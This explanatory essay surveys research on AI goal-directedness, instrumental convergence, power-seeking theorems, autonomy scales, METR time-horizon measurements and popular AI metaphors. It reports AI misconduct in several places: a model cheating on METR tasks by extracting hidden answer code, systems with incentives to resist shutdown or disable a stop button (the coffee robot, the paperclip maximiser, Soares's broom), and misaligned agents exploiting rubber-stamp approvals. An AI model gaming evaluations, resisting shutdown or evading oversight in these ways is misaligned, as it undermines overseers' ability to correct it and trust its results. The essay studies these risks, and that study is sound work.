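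Poor results could still reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by first testing each skill on its own, then calculating how well the model would do on a larger task if it used those skills fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

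Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, and full use of the model's skills would give 17 cm. If the model averages 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 on simulated block-stacking tasks. Height measurements were noisy, so a careful builder would measure each block several times. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most models therefore fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one once and built a poor tower.

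The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell far short of its full ability. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the scores are out of date. The method is still useful because it distinguishes failing to use an ability from lacking it. However, it measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and a model trained to be brief may take fewer measurements as a result of that training.

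*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also examined a model's internal state. The study tested how well GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with public weights, could move to a target square on grids of different sizes. The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

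When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. They suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

They also trained small programs to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry but showed roughly where the model and its target were. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been mistakes about where things were. The researchers could not reliably change the model's moves by editing this internal activity, so it is unclear whether the model uses the map to choose its moves.

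Choosing a goal differs from pursuing one. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and Perszyk (2026) let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept exploiting the first solution they found or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved similarly.

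In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internal states. They are right that every score above depends on someone's choice of candidate goals. But once an observer has named a goal, predictions based on it can turn out false. For example, an observer who says the model's goal is to reach the target square would predict that it leaves a useless key alone, but in 17% of runs it didn't.

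### Instrumental convergence

A system that pursues a goal has a reason to do whatever helps achieve it. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means are useful for a very wide range of goals, so an observer can predict them without knowing the system's final goal. Its best-known advocates are Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the usual examples of aims that serve many different goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that a robot can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep operating. A system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, because it would probably make fewer paperclips after the change. Money, computing power and information help with most projects.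 Tarsney groups nearly all of these under power, the ability to get what one wants.

In a related result, MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can influence a distant goal only through some intermediate condition, its goal-directedness score for that condition must be at least as high as its score for the goal. A system with plans for next week therefore also shows goal-directedness about tomorrow, so observers don't have to wait a week for evidence that it is pursuing a goal.

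A system can pursue a goal without malice, hatred or consciousness. A chess engine protects its queen because losing it would make winning less likely. The risk argument applies the same reasoning to a system's off switch. It requires that the system plans far enough ahead to foresee that a shutdown would interfere with its goal, can act to prevent the shutdown, and has no competing aim that outweighs the benefit of doing so. This claim is more specific than the rebellion that headlines about "rogue" AI suggest, and people can test each part of it.

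Critics dispute the last condition most often. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that something can be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires the even stronger claim that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

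### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace intuition about power-seeking with proof. They considered systems that choose perfectly in a simplified world with a finite number of states, each with a reward. They defined a state's power, roughly, as the reward a system can expect from that state onward, averaged over many possible goals.

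If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a system that is permanently shut down receives 1/2 on average, because it can only get the reward of that one state. A system that can choose the better of two states and stay there receives 2/3 on average, the mean of the higher of two random numbers, so having more options gives it more power in this sense.

A counting argument connects power to behaviour. Suppose a system can either accept shutdown or enter a room with three places where it could stay forever, and its only goal is to maximise its long-run average reward. If the four rewards are all different, shutdown is best in a quarter of the ways to assign them. With 99 places in the room, it is best in 1% of them. Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this result, in which "most reward functions" means most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. In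 the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it better to avoid the ghosts and stay alive, even though most of these functions are very different from the game's real score.

The theorems cover optimal choices in finite worlds that the system can observe completely, and real systems meet none of these conditions. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the results beyond optimal choices to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. But *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes explicit that the prediction holds for trained systems only to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on.

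Thorstad raises three objections. One is that a tendency to avoid shutdown is not a tendency to disempower people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such systems would also gather resources at others' expense, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power harms other agents. Under their technical definition, even a system whose goal is to save whales seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to save them.

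Thorstad also shows how easily the count can change. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a closed network of harmless states in which the system counts sheep forever. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room still has three places to stay, the best state is in Dreamland for 97% of reward assignments. By the original reasoning, most systems would choose to enter Dreamland. A defender could reply that a sensible system would value all the Dreamland states about equally, so they should count as one. Thorstad finds this reply reasonable, but it gives up the assumption that made shutdown look unlikely. I find this the most damaging objection to the counting argument, because the argument's result depends on how someone chooses to divide the world into states.

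Thorstad's remaining objection is that developers don't choose a system's goals at random when they train it, so the fact that most shuffled versions of its values would favour avoiding shutdown is little evidence about the values it actually has. Similarly, Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, so it isn't luck that he commits no crimes, even though he could commit many. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

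This objection is reassuring only to the extent that training is reliable. Thorstad cites the moral understanding of language models. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But such an answer is weak evidence of how a model would act. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, described the right way to measure blocks and then did something else. Training can also produce goals that developers did not intend. Thorstad mentions an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He replies that many such cases involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the kind of failure the argument for catastrophe needs.

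Tarsney defends a limited version of the instrumental convergence thesis. He proves that power is a convergent goal in a more general setting, but also that an observer often can't tell which of two options offers more power without knowing what the system wants, in which case the thesis predicts nothing. It becomes more informative when a system has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. If he is right, the thesis predicts little about the everyday behaviour of current systems but more about the behaviour of a superintelligence with few effective rivals.

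*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) likewise treats the thesis as conditional and tests it on language models. A judge model scores the models' responses to six kinds of task on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the cut-off for convergent behaviour. Because the result could depend on the judge, the paper also measures how often two judges agree.

### The objection that language models only imitate agents

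Language models learn from text that people wrote, much of it about people pursuing goals, so a model that writes "I want to keep running" may be reproducing a familiar kind of sentence. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that the tendency to anthropomorphise misleads people about language models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the narrower point that behaviour that looks intentional is not evidence that a system has intentions. Dennett's intentional stance is a practical way to predict a system's behaviour and implies nothing about what the system is like inside.

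For safety, the practical strategy is usually enough. Once developers connect a model to tools, its output can delete files or transfer money, and the effects are the same whether the system wanted them or imitated someone who did. GPT-OSS-20B fetched the key whenever it needed one, and an observer could have predicted this from its goal without deciding whether it really wanted to reach the target. Some philosophers go further. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes their view, interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs and desires if and only if they predict its actions well enough.

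The reply works only if the predictions stay accurate in new situations, and according to the same paper, researchers lack a systematic way to test this for beliefs. An imitation may fail in situations that the text it came from doesn't cover, or may carry over habits unrelated to the task. On the grid without a door, the assigned goal predicted most of the model's moves, but someone who also knew that games often reward players for collecting keys would have had a better chance of predicting its detours.

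## Autonomy: how much a system does without people

Autonomy is separate from capability and goal-directedness. People use the word in at least four senses, and an argument that is sound for one sense can fail for another.

### Four meanings of autonomy

Permitted autonomy is what people allow a system to do without asking them. A shop that lets a customer-service agent refund up to $50 has granted it a little autonomy. Exhibited autonomy is how long a system keeps working without help. An agent with permission to run all night may still get stuck after four minutes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a similar distinction in philosophy between negative freedom, the absence of external constraints, and positive freedom, the capacity to pursue goals without assistance.

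Independence from correction is the degree to which people are unable to stop or redirect a system. It would increase if someone removed the off-switch, or if the system acted too fast for anyone to respond or got around its controls. Warnings about loss of control are mostly about this kind of autonomy.

Philosophers usually use "autonomy" to mean governing oneself by one's own reasons. Adewumi and colleagues summarise several theories of it. On the procedural theory, people are autonomous when they act on desires they want to have, so a smoker who gives in to an unwanted craving is not acting autonomously. Substantive theories also require that people act on the right values, but critics object that it is unclear which values are right. For Kant, autonomy meant acting on moral principle instead of desire.

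A prisoner of conscience can be autonomous in the philosophers' sense even though the guards let them do almost nothing. A thermostat is nearly the opposite, since it works without help but has no reasons of its own, and anyone can turn it off.

### Three scales

Scales of automation are older than modern AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a 2026 scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines remotely. Engineers later agreed on six levels for cars, from no automation to a car that never needs a driver. Three recent scales apply the idea to AI in general. Morris and colleagues, whose performance levels for AGI appeared earlier, describe the AI's role, Feng and colleagues the user's role, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel what the system can carry out.

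| Level | Morris and colleagues: the AI's role | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: what the system can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | No such level | Only what the person in charge dictates |
| 1 | Tool: handles minor sub-tasks under full human control | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help | A single automated task |
| 2 | Consultant: does substantial work, but only when asked | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work | A range of tasks, while a person stands ready to take over |
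| 3 | Collaborator: works as an equal | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Most tasks, with human input on critical decisions |
| 4 | Expert: leads, while a person guides it or does sub-tasks | Approver: removes obstacles and signs off important actions | All tasks, in certain circumstances |
| 5 | Agent: fully autonomous | Observer: can only watch or use an emergency off-switch | All tasks, without oversight or control |

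The labels are easy to confuse. For example, "consultant" refers to the AI at Level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale, but to the user at Level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale. At Level 5, Morris and colleagues assume that the system knows when to consult people, whereas Feng and colleagues describe an agent that gives its user no way to contribute. A personal assistant that ran a household alone but phoned its owner before any unusual purchase could reach Level 5 on the first scale but not on the second.

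The scales also treat capability differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define their levels largely by what the system can do, so a more capable system tends to rank higher. Morris and colleagues say that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level people choose. They note that someone teaching a new driver might choose a car with no automation even when driverless cars are available.

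### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues go furthest in separating autonomy from ability. They imagine a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and an agent whose model, tools, computer and underlying ability are the same at every level of autonomy. At Level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms and summarises articles. At Level 3, the agent plans and searches but asks the user which areas to explore further. At Level 4, it asks for little more than passwords and a final decision on the format. At Level 5, it writes the whole report alone.

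Coding agents show that permitted autonomy is a design choice. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asks users to approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. If fixing a bug takes 40 actions, a user might make 40 decisions under the first setting and none under the second, with the same model and the same task.

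Exhibited autonomy also depends on capability. With automatic approval, a weak agent may damage the program at the fifth action and spend the remaining 35 making the damage worse. A user could have prevented this by rejecting the fifth action, so approval steps also affect how well the work turns out.

User approvals help only if the user pays attention. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem and warn that a misaligned agent could take advantage of it. They also compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that first needs a single click of approval. The two are at different levels of autonomy but pose similar risks.

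The proposed test for measuring autonomy also does not fully separate it from capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first works alone, and a user then gives it more and more help until its success rate passes a threshold. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 85% when it can consult the user. It would be at Level 3. A stronger model that succeeded on 85% alone would be at Level 5, even if it had the same permissions.

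*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that controls an agent, without running the agent. This is closer to a measure of permitted autonomy, and it is cheaper and safer. Feng and colleagues object that the code doesn't show how users and agents interact. For instance, an inspector could find the line that requests approval but couldn't tell whether anyone reads the request.

### How METR measures time horizons

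A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

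P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. If h is one hour and b is 1, the agent has a 20% chance of success on a four-hour task and an 80% chance on a 15-minute one, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes.

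The first four estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
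| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Not given |

METR's January update put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, or growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. The rise from one hour to at least 16 between February 2025 and April 2026 is four doublings in 14 months, or one every three and a half months.

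The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis included people's failed attempts. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

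Equal multiples of a time horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Long horizons are the hardest to measure. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used for these figures. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of those. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially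 but models are weaker where success depends on judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

### Why a long horizon is not unsupervised work

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and METR states explicitly that it does not measure how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents typically finish tasks several times faster than people do, so a task that takes a person 16 hours might take an agent two or three. *When AI builds itself* blurs this distinction when it says METR found that Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours.

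The 50% standard is also far too low for unsupervised work, such as managing a company's accounts. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and mistakes have no consequences outside the test. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who already knew the code would often be faster. An agent that can do a freelancer's two-hour task may therefore be unable to do two hours of an experienced employee's ordinary work.

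An agent that works alone may also reach its result in a way that nobody would have allowed. METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, as an employer would who checked only whether the work appeared finished. METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement.

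### How people use autonomous agents

Anthropic measured exhibited autonomy by recording how long each Claude Code turn lasted before Claude finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to the increase, along with model capability.

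Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts the longest turns, then about 42 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours on METR's earlier set of tasks. It warns that the two are not directly comparable. The contrast is weak evidence, because an agent that worked seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. The smooth rise across model releases supports the conclusion better.

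People also supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users therefore gave Claude Code more permission but also interrupted it more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. Harder tasks, which need more human input, could also explain some of the interruptions. Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

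Anthropic separately examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%), although mistakes in complex tasks are probably harder to spot. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible.

Claude made these classifications itself, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the results before using them. The data also predate Mythos Preview and the stronger models that followed, so agents may now run for much longer. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20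 hours a week, so even a one-in-a-thousand turn happens often.

### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the more control people hand over to an agent, the greater the risks. A chatbot's wrong answer is a single error, but an agent may use a wrong answer to choose a tool, then use the tool's output to choose its next action, so errors accumulate. Actions that are safe one at a time can also be harmful in combination. An agent given access to its user's bank account for shopping could also empty the account.

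Mitchell and colleagues call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. Developers of less autonomous agents decide which functions the agent can use and can block some of them, such as contact with outsiders. A fully autonomous agent can create security breaches that its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy and favour systems that leave people some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

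This line is hard to apply to coding agents, which routinely write and run new code. An agent that needed approval for every command would still match the top level in Mitchell and colleagues' table, where the model "creates & executes new code". It would fall below the line only if the approval step counted as a predefined constraint. Adewumi and colleagues also oppose full autonomy, but they mean AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. A coding agent on automatic approval doesn't fit that description as long as it works on the task its user set. Adewumi and colleagues add that an unsupervised weapon could threaten humanity even if it only adapted to its surroundings and never chose its own objectives. Serious danger therefore doesn't require self-government in the philosophers' sense.

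Mitchell and colleagues' claim that risk rises with autonomy rests mainly on reasoning and on a review of research, product marketing and news reports. In Anthropic's data, the kind of action appears to matter at least as much as autonomy. Claude rated groups of actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 and 4.8. These scores are compatible with the claim, since moving the chemicals would presumably be more dangerous with nobody watching.

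Feng and colleagues describe two situations in which full autonomy could be justified. In one, the information is so complex that a user's involvement would introduce errors. In the other, the agent works in a closed environment and cannot affect the outside world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also allow exceptions, but only for systems that are contained, reliably aligned and significantly limited in capability.

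### High automation with strong human control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats automation and human control as two separate scales, so more of one need not mean less of the other. He recommends that designers aim for a high level of both. A lift, for example, moves people between floors automatically, but passengers choose the floor and can press an emergency button. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) adds that designers can fail through too much automation with too little control, or the reverse.

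Kasirzadeh and Gabriel appear to contradict this when they say that greater autonomy always means less frequent or weaker oversight. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as acting without external direction or control, so the trade-off follows almost automatically. Shneiderman's automation is closer to the amount of work the machine does, and people can delegate a lot of work while keeping the power to stop the machine. Experienced Claude Code users did roughly this when they approved fewer individual actions and interrupted more often.

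Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, and to focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in that advice, because approval steps make its product slower to use. But someone who has to approve hundreds of routine commands is likely to stop reading them.

The power to intervene is little use if people can't act in time. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before anyone reacts. If a program places 1,000 orders a second and its supervisor needs five seconds to notice a fault and press stop, the program will have sent 5,000 orders by then. Designers can limit the program's speed or the size of its trades, but either limit reduces the benefit of automation.

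Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, extends Shneiderman's reply to superintelligence, arguing that fully autonomous superintelligent agents would not necessarily act against human interests, because autonomy and control "can go hand in hand". A lift combines the two, but it can't anticipate or prevent an emergency stop. A superintelligent agent might be able to do both, and it would have a reason to if a shutdown would interrupt its goal. Designers of such a system would have to show that the off-switch still worked when the agent could foresee its use.

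## Monsters, runaway machines and genies: what the popular metaphors claim

Most people describe AI by comparing it to something they already know rather than in terms of capability, goals or autonomy. Some of these comparisons express part of a technical argument quite precisely. Others add things that are not in any of the definitions, such as hatred, a body or a moment of awakening, and listeners can easily mistake these additions for the technical argument.

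### What people compare AI to without prompting

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They recruited 12,933 people over 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and analysed 11,790 valid metaphors. Software sorted most of the answers into 50 clusters by meaning, and the researchers merged these by hand into 20. The table shows some of the merged clusters.

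| AI is like a … | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot (including the Terminator) | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Genie, wizard or fortune-teller | 4% | No clear change |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
| God | 1% | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

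The researchers also scored each metaphor for human-likeness, warmth and competence. For human-likeness, they used a language model's probabilities to estimate whether the wording treated AI as a person or a thing. For warmth, they turned each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers, and calculated:

warmth = cos(m, W − C)

Here m is the metaphor's list of numbers, W is the average for words associated with warmth, and C the average for words associated with coldness. The result is 1 if the metaphor points exactly in the warm direction and −1 if it points the opposite way. They measured competence similarly.

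On average, every group of metaphors portrayed AI as warm and competent, except "thief", which portrayed it as competent but cold. Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Americans were therefore shifting from computer metaphors towards friend and teacher metaphors, rather than towards monster metaphors.

The scores reflect the associations of words, which can differ from what the speaker meant. For example, "shoddy thief" counted as warm and "like an imaginary friend" as cold. Averages over thousands of answers are more trustworthy than individual scores. The groups are also broad. Most people who chose a genie had its magical abilities in mind, so the 4% figure does not measure how many Americans were worried about badly worded wishes.

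Age, gender, ethnicity, survey date and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in people's trust in AI. Adding the metaphors and the three scores raised this to 21%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. The survey can't show whether the metaphors caused the trust, and it predates the AI agents of 2026. Making Science Public (2025), a blog that has catalogued AI metaphors since 2024, reports that the mix of metaphors has since shifted.

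### The main metaphors compared

Public debate about risk relies on a different set of comparisons, many of them much older than AI.

| Metaphor | Technical claim it carries | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankenstein's creature | Makers can lose control of what they make | A body, loneliness and revenge | Copies, and customers who pay for them |
| Golem (a clay servant) | A system can follow orders without judgment | A body, and magic that brings it to life | Behaviour learned from data |
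| Runaway train or chain reaction | A process can outrun the people in charge | Momentum that needs no further decisions | The people who fund and run it |
| Genie, sorcerer's apprentice, paperclip maximiser | A system can meet the stated goal and violate the intended one | Magical power, sometimes malice | Goals that nobody stated |
| Terminator | A capable system may resist being switched off | An awakening, android soldiers, time travel | Gradual loss of control |
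| Pandora's box | Some releases are irreversible | One act that frees every evil | Systems that a company can withdraw |
| Alien mind or shoggoth (a shapeless monster) | Developers don't understand a model's inner workings | A hidden, hostile self | The human writing it learned from |
| Stochastic parrot | Fluent text is not proof of understanding | An animal that only repeats | New discoveries, and actions taken through tools |
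| Tool | People choose the purpose and bear responsibility | A hand that is always on it | Agents that run unsupervised |

### Creatures, runaway machines and opened boxes

In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist brings a creature to life and abandons it, and it takes revenge. *AIs as Modern Genies*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, describes the novel as the story of a scientist who thought he could create life but failed to take responsibility for it. That lesson applies to AI developers whether or not their systems have feelings. The creature's motive doesn't carry over, because a misaligned system can cause harm without having a grievance.

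The golem of Jewish legend is a closer match. In the Prague version, a clay figure guards its community to an unreasonable extreme until someone erases the word on its forehead. The golem bears no grudge, and erasing the word stops it, whereas researchers can't yet guarantee that they could stop a very capable AI. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, used the golem in the title of his book *God & Golem, Inc.* Elon Musk chose a more hostile being in 2014, when he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

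Comparisons with runaway vehicles are about speed. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, pointed out that a car may hit a wall before its driver can react. His example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity shows that a runaway process can also be slow. The owner may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped the machines at any time but didn't know he needed to. The factory is autonomous in the sense that it runs without correction, which requires neither superhuman intelligence nor a hostile machine.

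A chain reaction involves growth as well as speed. Stuart Russell's essay *Of myths and moonshine* opens with the physicist Leo Szilard, who feared in 1939, after demonstrating uranium fission, that the world was headed for grief. If 1,000 atoms split and each generation of splitting atoms is 10% larger than the last, about 117,000 atoms are splitting after 50 generations. If each generation is 10% smaller, about five are.

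Good's intelligence explosion has a similar tipping point, which depends on whether AI systems get better at improving AI faster than the improvements get harder to find. But the comparison is misleading about momentum, because a nuclear chain reaction continues without human action, whereas each new generation of AI has so far needed people to buy chips and approve a training run. The comparison will fit better as AI systems take over more of that work.

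In Greek myth, Pandora opens a jar and releases evils that nobody can put back. Wiener made the same point in 1949 when he wrote, in a passage that Vice reproduces, that the genie in the bottle "will not willingly go back". These metaphors are accurate for a model whose weights are public, since anyone with a copy can keep using it, but much less accurate for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can withdraw it.

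### The genie and the misspecified goal

A genie grants a wish exactly as worded, and the person who made it regrets it. King Midas asks Dionysus for the power to turn everything he touches into gold, and loses his bread, wine and daughter. Wiener retells W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. Wiener concludes that people who can't interfere with a machine once it has started should check beforehand that its purpose is the one they want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

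Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, restated the genie story as a claim about optimisation. When a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so does not worsen the objective and may improve it slightly. If people care about one of those other variables, the result can be terrible.

Nate Soares used an example from the Disney film *Fantasia* in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a 2017 talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the film, Mickey Mouse is a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares imagines the broom as a program that chooses actions with a high expected score, and compares its scores with Mickey's.

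| Outcome | Broom's score | Mickey's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cauldron full | 1 | 1 |
| Workshop flooded | Not counted | −10 |
| It's funny | Not counted | +0.2 |
| Someone gets killed | Not counted | −1,000,000 |

Suppose the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full. More buckets would raise this to 99.99%, in case of a leak, but would flood the workshop:

Broom: 0.999 if it stops, 0.9999 if it continues

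Mickey: 0.999 if it stops, 0.9999 − 10 = −9.0001 if it continues

The broom keeps carrying water to gain 0.0009 points, while Mickey loses about 10. The goal looked modest, since a full cauldron earns one point however many buckets the broom carries. But the broom maximises the probability that the cauldron is full, and it can nearly always find some way to raise that probability slightly.

Mickey could add a button and give the broom 1 point for being suspended whenever someone has pressed it. Suspension would then guarantee the broom 1 point, while trying to fill the cauldron would give it an expected score of only 0.999, so it would have an incentive to get the button pressed. Mickey could remove that incentive by subtracting 0.001 from the score for suspension to make the two outcomes equal. But the broom would then have no incentive to keep the button working, and might build a helper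 that ignored it. In 2017, Soares knew of no method that solved all these problems at once.

The paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment Bostrom made famous, gives the broom unlimited ability. A superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the world into paperclips. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) explains why intelligence alone wouldn't prevent this. For any mind that prefers one outcome to another, one can describe a mind with the opposite preference, so a mind that finds paperclips foolish has a possible counterpart that doesn't. This shows that such a system is conceivable, but not that it is likely. Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking theorems, that developers don't choose goals at random, applies here too.

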